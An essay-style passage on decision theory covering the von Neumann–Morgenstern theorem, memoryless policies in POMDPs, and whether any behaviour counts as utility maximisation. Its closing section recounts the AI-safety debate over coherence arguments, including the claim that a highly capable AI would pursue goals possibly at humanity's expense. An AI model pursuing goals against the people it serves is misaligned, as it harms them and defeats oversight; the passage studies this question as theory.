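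### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The cleaner's utilities came from a scoring rule. Nobody scores people or animals this way, so their utilities would have to come from something else. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Whatever determines the utilities must therefore fix the sizes of the gaps between them as well as their order.

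Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the gaps between options in a preference ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chances in the lottery are adjusted until the person doesn't mind which they get. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

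Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for all lotteries over a set of outcomes if an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as K, and M at least as much as L, it likes M at least as much as K.
- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L. No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable.
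- Independence: if it prefers M to L, it also prefers a chance p of M to the same chance of L, provided that p is above 0 and the remaining chance leads to the same thing in both cases.

The theorem is that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers M to L exactly when M has the higher expected value of u.

The proof constructs u by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome w is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and u(w) is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced by its equivalent lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to one between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best is the expected value of u. Since the agent prefers a higher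 probability of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function au + b, with a > 0, represents the same preferences as u, so the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. It also takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. Leonard Savage's theorem (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences.

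How much the theorem assumes depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, because an agent that has to choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, completeness is open to doubt, because someone may have no settled judgement about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

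The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Alternative theories weaken or drop independence more often than any other condition, and people's choices in experiments often violate it. Hibbard points out that an agent can still make decisions without continuity or independence, though its choices may change in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change. An agent whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive may have no best action to choose.

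The four conditions apply to an agent's choices, whatever program produces them. Imagine a device that reads the odds on two lottery tickets for the same prize and takes the one with the better odds. Its choices meet all four conditions, so the theorem provides a utility function that assigns 1 to the prize and 0 to nothing. Yet the device has no world model and stores no utilities; it only compares the numbers printed on the tickets. A program that exactly maximises the expected value of some function will satisfy the conditions, but satisfying them doesn't show that a program works that way. Treating preferences as judgements brings the theorem closer to what goes on inside an agent, but the theorem still doesn't explain how the agent arrived at those judgements.

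Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, remarking that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate. In a 2011 article, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further, arguing that theorems of this type can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule that agents should maximise expected utility.

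*Ideal agent*, a page by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, describes the theorem's account of utility maximisation as purely behavioural. Strictly, the account covers even less than behaviour, since it deals with a collection of separate choices and not with what an agent does over time. Dovetail therefore uses "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction and contains a representation of value, a world model and a planning process. The four conditions can't establish that an agent's program is of this kind.

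## When a rule without memory does as well as a utility maximiser

An agent that neither predicts nor remembers can still achieve the highest expected utility possible for any agent. Whether it does depends largely on how much of the environment's state it perceives. If it perceives the whole state, memory adds nothing. If part of the state is hidden, the loss from having no memory can range from zero to nearly all the utility the agent could have gained.

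### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent does a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the environment reached s. The utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

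In a fully observed process, the agent can tell the state from the percept. In a partially observed one (a POMDP), each state s produces a percept o with probability p(o | s), and different states can produce the same percept. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, point out that a process is fully observed as long as no two states can produce the same percept, even if the percept is not a copy of the state.

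If the process is fully observed and has finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless rule is optimal. No agent function has a higher expected utility from any starting state, even if it uses the whole history or tosses coins. The proof relies on the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. This has the same form as Hibbard's equations, but with states in place of histories, so there are only as many unknowns as states.

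First, the equation has exactly one solution. Putting any guess at V into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new ones differ by at most γd, because the equation multiplies future values by γ, and neither averaging nor taking a maximum can widen the gap. At γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds reduce any difference to less than 0.003% of its original size. All guesses therefore converge on the same function, V*.

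No agent function can do better than V*. If the initial guess is 0 everywhere, one round gives the best possible reward for an agent with one step left. With n steps left, the agent chooses an action, collects its reward and arrives in a state s′. The best it can do from there depends only on s′ and the n − 1 remaining steps, whatever happened before. So n rounds give the best result over n steps for any agent, with or without memory. Rewards after step n matter less and less as n grows, and the n-round values approach V*.

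Finally, a memoryless rule attains V*. The rule assigns each state s an action a that gives the maximum in the Bellman equation, so V*(s) equals r(s, a) plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. Applying this equation again at each later state shows that the rule's expected utility from s is V*(s).

Suppose that the two-room cleaner gets a second sensor, which shows whether the other room is dirty. It now perceives the whole state. At γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation has this solution:

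| This room | Other room | Best action | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | Wait | 7.85 |
| clean | dirty | Cross | 15.35 |
| dirty | clean | Suck | 17.85 |
| dirty | dirty | Suck | 24.22 |

In the second row, crossing loses 1 point and takes the cleaner to a dirty room, while the room it has just left has a 5% chance of becoming dirty. The value of crossing is therefore −1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 17.85 + 0.05 × 24.22) = 15.35. Waiting one step before crossing would give only about 14.2.

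A cleaner that looks up its action in this table is a utility maximiser, since no agent function does better in this world. It is also a reactive agent, because its program predicts nothing. Someone had to solve the Bellman equation, but could do that before switching the cleaner on.

The theorem applies only if the current state and action determine the reward. If the cleaner is penalised for the longest time a room has stayed dirty, the state must therefore record that time. A fixed end date causes a similar problem. On the last step, the cleaner shouldn't cross into a dirty room, because crossing reduces its reward and it will have no time to clean. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) deals with this by making the time step part of the state.

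### Two states that look alike

The theorem fails when two states that need different actions share a percept. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with an environment of two states and one percept. Suppose the agent can push or pull a lever, and that pushing is right in state 1 and pulling is right in state 2. The right action earns +1 and moves the environment to the other state, while the wrong action earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged.

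An agent with memory can alternate between pushing and pulling. If its first action is right, all the others are too, and at γ = 0.9 it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If its first action is wrong, the environment stays in the same state, so the second action and all later ones are right, and the agent earns −1 + 9 = 8. The agent needs to remember only its last action, because the environment is always in state 2 after a push and in state 1 after a pull.

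A deterministic memoryless rule gives the same action every time, because the percept never changes. Suppose the agent always pushes and the environment starts in state 1. The first push is right, the environment moves to state 2, and every later push is wrong. The total is 1 − 9 = −8, or −10 if the environment starts in state 2.

Tossing a fair coin at each step is also a memoryless rule, and it earns 0 on average. No loaded coin does better if both starting states are equally likely, but if the designer knows that the environment starts in state 1, a coin that gives "push" about 53% of the time earns roughly 0.03. Randomising never beats the best deterministic rule in a fully observed process, but here it adds at least 8 points because it stops the agent from choosing wrongly for ever.

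If the rewards are R and −R instead of 1 and −1, the fixed action loses 2γR/(1 − γ) compared with alternating, even when its first step is right. At γ = 0.9 this is 18R. Because R can be any size, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily high absolute loss. The coin's loss, 10R, also grows without limit as R increases.

This is correct, but it makes the example sound more dramatic than it is. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies every agent's earnings by 1,000, and the two sets of utilities represent the same preferences under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A rule's position between the worst and best possible results is more informative. With rewards of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, those results are −10 and 10. The fixed action, at −8, is a tenth of the way up, and the coin is halfway. As γ approaches 1, the fixed action falls towards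 the bottom, while the coin stays in the middle.

Even a memoryless rule that tosses a coin can do badly in a larger environment, such as a ring of a hundred states that all produce the same percept. Each state has a different right action, and only that action moves the environment to the next state. In the long run, no memoryless rule can be right on more than one step in a hundred, whereas an agent that knows where it started and can count is right every time.

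Hidden states also make it harder to define the best rule. In a fully observed process, one rule is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues describe an environment with two states that look the same to the agent, each reached from a different starting state. Action A earns 100 in the first and −100 in the second, and action B does the reverse. Any change to the rule that helps an agent from one starting state hurts an agent from the other, so no memoryless rule is best unless we specify how likely each start is.

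### Coins, clocks and counters

The original cleaner, which can't see the other room, gains from randomness for the same reason as the agent with the lever. The percept [A, clean] is the same whether B is clean or has been dirty for an hour. These are its average points per step in the long run, without discounting:

| What the cleaner can use | What it does in a clean room | Average |
|---|---|---|
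| Current percept | Stays for good | 0.50 |
| Current percept and a random device | Crosses with probability 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Current percept and a step counter | Crosses after ten steps | 0.78 |
| Percepts of both rooms | Crosses when the other room is dirty | 0.92 |

In every case, the cleaner sucks when its room is dirty. The three-line rule, which crosses whenever its room is clean, averages only 0.07 because it spends most of its time making penalised moves to rooms that are already clean. The best deterministic memoryless rule is to settle in one room and ignore the other.

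A crossing probability of 0.12 is about the best choice if it has to be the same in both rooms. On average, the cleaner then stays long enough for some dirt to build up next door, though it sometimes leaves far too early or too late. Counting makes the timing regular and adds another 0.05 points per step, bringing the score to 0.78. No other fixed waiting time does noticeably better. The remaining gap to 0.92 exists because the cleaner can't see the other room, and adding memory can't close it.

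Randomising doesn't always help this much. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes an endless row of cells in which the agent perceives only the colour of its current cell. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell along. The wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. At γ = 0.9, the best deterministic memoryless rule earns about 4.0 out of a possible 10, and simulations suggest that randomising adds almost nothing. An agent with a clock can earn all 10 by following a fixed list of actions, one for each time step, because nothing in this environment happens by chance.

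Sinha and Mahajan also prove that an agent whose rule can change with the time step gains nothing from randomising as well. This holds whatever memory the agent has, provided the designer has chosen how that memory updates. In the lever example, alternating by the clock earns at least 8, while the coin earns 0.

### The cost of finding a rule

Considering only memoryless rules makes the designer's search easier, though still not easy. The cleaner has four percepts and four actions, so it has only 4⁴ = 256 deterministic memoryless rules. The lookup table that covers three steps has 84 rows, which can be filled in 4⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰, ways.

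Computer scientists compare such problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem. For a fully observed process, finding an optimal rule reduces to a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Müller and Montúfar collect the results for partially observed processes:

- Finding the best history-dependent rule over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in that class.
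- Over an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every case.
- Finding the best memoryless rule is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than those in NP, though nobody has proved it. One difference is that a computer can quickly calculate the value of a given deterministic memoryless rule, because the rule and the environment together form a random process with no choices left in it. Finding the best such rule is hard because there may be too many to try. A history-dependent rule is hard even to write down, because a table of it needs a number of rows that grows exponentially with the horizon.

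Finding even a nearly optimal rule is hard in general. According to *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 2013), a fast method for finding memoryless rules with a guaranteed quality of approximation exists only if P = NP, and one for history-dependent rules only if P = PSPACE. Few people expect either equality to hold. These results don't rule out a method that finds good randomised memoryless rules under mild conditions, and *Open Problem* (Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar, 2016) asks for one.

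All this computation is for finding a rule. A designer can do it in advance, and the agent then only has to look up its action (limits on the agent's own computing are a separate issue).

### How well memoryless rules do on test problems

The lever and the ring show that memoryless rules can fail, but they were designed to make them fail. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, thought such examples had given memoryless rules an undeservedly bad reputation. They tested the rules on 28 problems from a public library for comparing algorithms.

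Each problem ran for 20 steps. Cohen and Parmentier wrote the search for the best memoryless rule as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave a commercial solver up to an hour per problem. The best history-dependent value took too much computation to find, so they calculated an upper bound on it and measured how far the memoryless rule fell below that bound, as a percentage of the bound.

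They report that the memoryless rule came within 20% of the optimum in about 60% of the problems. The share in their detailed results is slightly higher, at 20 of 28 problems (71%). The losses are measured against an upper bound on the optimum, so the actual losses may be smaller. In three problems the gap was 0.0%, so memory gave practically no advantage.

In other problems, memory helped a great deal. The largest gap between the best memoryless rule and the bound was 122%, in a problem called "tiger", which means that the rule's score was negative while the bound was positive. In the standard version of this problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before it opens one. Each sound is a weak clue to where the tiger is. An agent with memory can listen several times and combine the clues, but an agent without memory has to act on the last sound it heard or keep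 listening.

These results are encouraging, but it is hard to know how far they generalise. Most problems in the library have fewer than twenty states, and nobody chose them to represent the situations agents face. The rules could also change with the time step, so although they used no past percepts, they had a clock, which is what an agent needs to solve the lever problem. A rule that had to be the same at every step might have done considerably worse.

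Cohen and Parmentier also found a use for memoryless rules inside an agent that has memory. At each step, their program estimates the current state from everything it has perceived so far. It then scores each action as if all its later choices, up to a short horizon, would be memoryless. The program will in fact use its memory again at the next step, but assuming otherwise greatly reduces the computation. On most of the problems, the program did at least as well as SARSOP, a leading solver, and took about half a second or less per decision. So an agent may need memory to estimate its current state but lose little by planning as if its later choices will be memoryless.

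van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, concentrated on finding memoryless rules faster. In a fully observed process, a method called policy iteration starts with any rule, works out its value in every state, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. It can make all the switches at once. With hidden states, the switches interfere. Changing what the cleaner does at step 3 alters the chance that B is dirty when the cleaner perceives [A, clean] at step 7, and an apparent improvement at step 7 may then do harm.

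Their method therefore changes the rule for only one time step before updating its calculations. It moves forwards through the steps, recalculating how likely each state is, and then backwards, recalculating what each action is worth. This order keeps the updates small. The rule's value never falls, and the method stops when no change at a single time step would raise it. The result is only a local optimum, since changing the rule at two steps together might still raise its value.

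One randomly generated problem with 20 states and six time steps had 16,777,216 possible rules, few enough for van Zuijlen and Antunes to check them all. The method found the best one after 11 improvements. In a problem with 200 states, 50 percepts, 50 actions and 20 time steps, it took 0.7 seconds, while a method that gradually adjusts the probabilities of a randomised rule took 516 seconds to reach the same value. The rules, like Cohen and Parmentier's, can change with the time step. These tests compare only ways of finding memoryless rules, so they add nothing to Cohen and Parmentier's evidence about how much worse such rules do than agents with memory.

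### Counting memory as part of the world

Any agent with memory can be redescribed as an agent without it. Fox gives the construction. Let m be the contents of the agent's memory and w the state of the world. Define a new environment as follows:

- Its state is the pair (m, w).
- Its percept is the pair (m, o), where o is the original percept.
- Its action is the pair (m′, a), where m′ is what the agent writes to memory and a is the original action.

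The rewards stay the same. In this new environment, the agent reads its memory as if through another sensor and writes to it as if through another actuator. A rule that depended on both memory and percept now depends on the percept alone, so it is memoryless.

For the lever, one bit added to the percept records whether the last action was a push or a pull. The rule is to pull after a push and push after a pull. After the first step, the bit also reveals the state of the lever's environment, so the enlarged process is fully observed and a deterministic memoryless rule can be optimal in it.

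The counting cleaner works the same way. If its counter is a dial on the wall that it can read and turn, the percept ([A, clean], 9) leads to the action (Wait, 10), and ([A, clean], 10) leads to (Right, 0). The cleaner moves just as it did before. The robots that left crumbs for one another were already using their environment in this way.

Whether an agent function is memoryless depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between the agent and its environment, as with the thermostat and its furnace switch. Fox mentions a program that learned to play Atari games from the four most recent screen frames. The program is memoryless if those four frames count as one percept, but if each frame is a separate percept, it has to remember the previous three.

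The construction shows how to describe a rule, but it doesn't make a good rule easier to find. With one bit of memory, the cleaner has 8 percepts and 8 actions, and the number of deterministic rules rises from 256 to 8⁸, or about 17 million. *The act of remembering* (2020) proves that a well-known learning algorithm can end up arbitrarily far from the optimum in an enlarged environment of this kind, even when the memory is large enough and the algorithm's estimates are perfect. Lusena and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they tried three search methods on ten problems, with up to four memory states in most of them. The searches were more likely to find an optimal rule when they had more memory than the rule needed.

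Sinha and Mahajan give a sufficient condition for a summary of the agent's history, updated after each percept, to replace the full history. The summary must predict the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value as well as the full history does. Some deterministic rule that depends only on the summary is then as good as any rule that uses the whole history. In a fully observed process, the current state meets this condition. In a partially observed process, so does the agent's belief, which is the probability of each state given everything the agent has perceived and done.

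The cleaner does not need a full belief calculation. Once it has left B clean, the number of steps since then fixes the probability that B is dirty. This count and the current percept are enough to predict the reward of each action and the cleaner's next percept and count. A list of the last ten percepts would not always be enough, because after ten steps in A it no longer shows when the cleaner left B.

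A cleaner with a counter and a suitable table of actions can be a utility maximiser even though half its world is hidden, and it is still a reactive agent. Moving the counter from the program to the wall makes the cleaner's agent function memoryless, but such a move does not change whether a program looks ahead.

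## Whether maximising utility is a more abstract description of behaviour

One way to explain how a cleaner can be both a utility maximiser and a reactive agent is that the two terms describe it at different levels. "Follows these rules" describes the mechanism, and "maximises U" describes the same system more abstractly, just as a chess program can be described by its code or as playing to win. This seems plainly right for some systems. But it may be possible to describe every system, even a rock, as maximising some utility function, in which case calling something a utility maximiser would convey nothing.

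### The compiled cleaner

The utility-based cleaner calculates 10p − 1 to decide whether to cross to the other room. With a 5% chance of dirt per step, the result first becomes positive when the cleaner would arrive three steps after last seeing that room clean. A programmer could do this calculation once and replace it with a compiled rule that sends the cleaner across at that point. The new program needs a counter, but it contains no probabilities or points and makes no predictions.

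If both programs start with the same information about the other room, they make the same choice at every step. If the dirt rate then changes, someone can enter the new rate in the calculating program's world model, but the compiled rule has no place to enter it.

| Chance of dirt per step | Steps since last look at which the calculating program arrives | Value of crossing under the compiled rule |
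|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | +1.71 |
| 5% | 3 | +0.43 |
| 2% | 6 | −0.41 |
| 1% | 11 | −0.70 |

At 1%, the compiled cleaner keeps crossing for dirt that is hardly ever there, and loses about 0.30 points per step in the long run. The calculating cleaner gains about 0.09. (It still looks only one visit ahead, and would earn 0.10 by staying in one room for good.)

Two programs with the same agent function act alike on every percept history, and therefore in every environment, so the calculating program adapts to new environments no better than the rule does. If nobody enters the new dirt rate, the calculating cleaner will also go on crossing after three steps. It could estimate the rate from how often dirt appears in its own room, but then it never had the compiled rule's agent function, because a long run of clean floors would have delayed its crossings even when the rate was 5%.

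As long as the agent functions match, the difference between the programs shows up only when someone changes part of one. The compiled rule combines the dirt rate and both point values into the number 3. Any rate between about 3.5% and 5.1% would have produced the same number, so nobody could recover the original rate from the rule.

### Newell, Marr and Dennett

Three well-known accounts explain how one system can have several true descriptions. They have different implications for the compiled cleaner, though people often treat them as the same account.

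Newell's address as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *The Knowledge Level* (1980), started from the levels that engineers already used for computers. The same machine is a set of electrical circuits, a set of logic circuits and, at the symbol level, a program that manipulates symbols. Newell proposed a knowledge level above the symbol level, where the system is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. This level has one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

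The principle doesn't specify any mechanism. Newell compared it to Fermat's principle in optics, which predicts that a ray of light follows the path that takes the least time. The light doesn't compare paths, and physicists can also describe the ray by ordinary causal laws. Similarly, a cleaner's counter could produce the choices that someone would predict from the cleaner's goals and knowledge.

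In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr divided the analysis of an information-processing system into three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the hardware. For the cleaner, the computational problem is to determine when a crossing is worth a point. The formula and the counter are two algorithms for solving it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, not levels of organisation, in which a whole sits above its parts.

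The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances that an observer can take to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on physics, the design stance relies on how the thing is supposed to work, and the intentional stance involves treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can expect it to take an undefended queen without knowing its code. If the program has a bug, the prediction may fail, and the observer has to go back to the design stance.

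Suppose the dirt rate drops to 1% and a display in each room shows the new rate. The compiled cleaner ignores the display and keeps crossing after three steps. Marr's account still explains why the number is three, because three was the right answer to the problem the designer solved. The calculation only has to explain the rule, so it needn't happen inside the cleaner. Dennett's observer, however, has to give up the intentional stance or attribute an odd, stubborn belief about dirt to the cleaner. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this stance reliably predicts its behaviour, so there is no further fact about the cleaner's insides to check.

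Newell would say that the knowledge-level description was an approximation that has stopped working. He thought there was no guarantee of how much of a system's behaviour such a description could cover. But he insisted that the levels are real. He pointed out that any object can be described by its mass, but not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit. Whether a circuit has a logic-level description is therefore a fact about the circuit, and he claimed the same for systems and the knowledge level.

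"Maximises U" might apply to everything, as mass does, or only to some things, as "is a logic circuit" does.

### A utility function for anything

The triviality objection is an argument that it is like mass:

1. Take any agent function f. Let U be 1 for every history in which each action is the one that f gives, and 0 for every other history.
2. An agent that follows f produces only histories with utility 1, whatever the environment does.
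3. No agent can get more than 1.
4. So f maximises expected utility, and since f could have been any agent function, every agent is a utility maximiser.

The argument is valid. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), uses a version in which the agent gets 1 at each time step when it acts as f would. This works only if every run lasts equally long, because otherwise an agent might score more by deviating once to avoid an early end. Scoring the whole history removes this requirement. An even more trivial function gives every history the same utility, so any behaviour maximises it.

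A thermostat maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it heats the room whenever the room is cold. A broken thermostat that never turns the heating on also maximises a function, one that gives 1 to histories in which the heating stays off. Shah's own examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A".

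The construction even covers a machine that moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, though it could stay where it is. If each move shows a strict preference for the next position, then B must have more utility than A, C more than B, and A more than C, which is impossible. Yet the machine perfectly maximises a function that gives a point for each of these moves. If it pays a penny per move, it loses money as the victim of the money pump does, but under this function each penny buys a move that has utility.

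Newell had anticipated something like this in a footnote. He considered adding preferences and expected values to his principle so that it would always determine an action, and concluded that no such principle exists. Formal systems of utilities can appear to provide one, but only by giving the agent preferences that directly specify every choice. He wrote that this "actually abandons the enterprise", because the actions no longer follow from goals and knowledge of the task.

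### Restricting the utility function

The obvious reply is to limit what U can depend on. If U can depend only on the current state, the cycling machine's behaviour can't have strictly higher utility than every alternative, because staying in the position with the highest utility would do at least as well as moving on. The ordinary thermostat still counts as a utility maximiser, with U higher when the room is comfortable.

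But this restriction rules out too much. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, and nobody thinks this is irrational. A defender could add "has been to Paris" to the state. But if the state may record the past, it could include a complete log of the agent's actions, and the trivial function becomes a function of states again. The restriction only works if someone fixes the list of states in advance and has a good reason for leaving things out.

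Markov rewards are a slightly looser restriction. They give a number to each state, or to each combination of a state, an action and perhaps the next state, but can't depend on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task a designer might want to specify with such rewards: a set of acceptable rules, an ordering of rules from better to worse, and an ordering of the possible sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

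One of their examples has two states with two actions each, which makes four memoryless rules. The designer accepts every rule except the one that takes action 2 in both states, and wants the three acceptable rules to be equally good and better than the fourth. The three would then all be optimal, so both actions would be optimal in each state. Taking action 2 in both states would therefore be optimal too, and the bad rule couldn't score less. If the designer lets the acceptable rules have different scores, a reward that favours action 1 in both states puts the bad rule last.

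Some failures have a simpler cause. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two rules that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No Markov reward can make one better than the other, because both earn the same reward.

These limits apply to real tasks, and Abel and colleagues also give fast algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But the results do little to answer the triviality objection, because they concern sets and orderings of rules, while the objection concerns one agent at a time. Any single memoryless rule is optimal under a Markov reward of 1 for the action that the rule gives in each state and 0 for every other action. The twitching robot and the cycling machine therefore both count as optimal under some reward of this kind.

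An agent that acts differently on different occasions in the same fully visible state is harder to describe as maximising utility, because both actions must have equal utility. Counting the agent's memory as part of the state removes this difficulty. Allowing several rewards also relaxes the limits on what can be described. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic rules can be characterised by a reward with several components.

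### Simplicity and prediction

Another reply is that any kind of utility function is acceptable if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains. The trivial function fails this test because its definition contains the whole of f. For a strong chess program, "win the game" passes, since a table of the program's moves would be extremely long.

A full utility description of the cleaner's behaviour has to include the scoring, the dirt rate and the instruction to maximise, which makes it longer than the compiled rule. By this standard, neither the compiled cleaner nor the calculating cleaner is a utility maximiser in any useful sense, even though the calculating cleaner has a utility function in its memory. The two behave identically, and the test measures only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between their programs.

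The result also depends on how much behaviour there is to explain. If both programs had the display of the current dirt rate and the calculating program read it, a rule that copied its choices would need a threshold for every possible rate, while the utility description would hardly grow. The comparison is also somewhat arbitrary, because what counts as short depends on the language of the description. Researchers have tried to turn such comparisons into numerical measures of fit.

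It seems better to ask whether the utility function predicts anything new. Suppose an observer has recorded a hundred of the cleaner's steps. Infinitely many agent functions fit this record, and each maximises its own trivial utility function, but they don't all give the same action for step 101. The observer can use the construction to predict that step only if they already know f, in which case they don't need a utility function.

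An observer who reads the display and thinks the cleaner values dirt at 10 points and moves at −1 can predict when it will next arrive. If the display changes to 2%, that should be six steps after its last look. The calculating cleaner arrives then, but the compiled one arrives after three steps. This description in terms of utility therefore has content, because its prediction could be false and is false for the compiled cleaner.

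This reply holds up better than the restrictions, but it makes whether an agent counts as a utility maximiser depend on which new cases the observer has in mind. The compiled cleaner, for example, passes every test if the only cases considered are those where dirt falls at 5%. The description is then between mass and a logic circuit, because a system can fail to fit it, but only relative to a range of circumstances that somebody has to choose.

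### The dispute over coherence arguments

The triviality objection became important in AI safety because of an argument about very capable AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, claimed that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. On this view, an agent that violates the rules of probability and expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy when a better one is available. People should not be able to notice such mistakes in a highly capable agent, so they should model it as an expected utility maximiser. Many readers went further and concluded that it would pursue goals in the world, possibly at humanity's expense.

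Shah argues that maximising expected utility doesn't imply being goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He adds that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is of little use to an observer who knows only which complete history an agent chose. The theorem's conditions mostly concern lotteries, and without lotteries they require little more than transitivity.

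He makes an exception for programs that explicitly represent a utility function. The function would have to be fairly simple to fit in the program, and he expects that simple functions would usually lead to goal-directed behaviour. He also agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine that just twitched, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorem.

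Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used. Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that none of the cited theorems shows that agents risk choosing a dominated strategy unless they maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, covers agents whose preferences meet its four conditions, and does not establish any penalty for failing to meet them.

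Money pumps are supposed to provide the penalty, and *Money-Pump Arguments* works through the conditions in detail. Completeness is a weak point in these arguments. Suppose an agent prefers fresh tea to stale tea but has no preference between coffee and either one. It might swap fresh tea for coffee and then coffee for stale tea, and end up worse off. It can avoid this without completing its preferences if it remembers which options it has given up and refuses anything worse than one of them. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim more precisely and proves it false, then looks for weaker versions that might be true.

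Grace defends a modest form of the original argument. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks that probability matters here and Shah's argument is only about logical possibility. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out.

She also denies that behaviour alone determines whether an agent is coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

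Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the program's internal preferences are for gym access and money, weighed differently each time, both the program and its owners have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects such corrections to make the program waste less and pursue ordinary goals more consistently, and it would be strange if they instead produced a preference for one particular sequence of actions.

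I think her reply works only by shifting the discussion to what is inside the agent. She acknowledges that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to something with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between lotteries.

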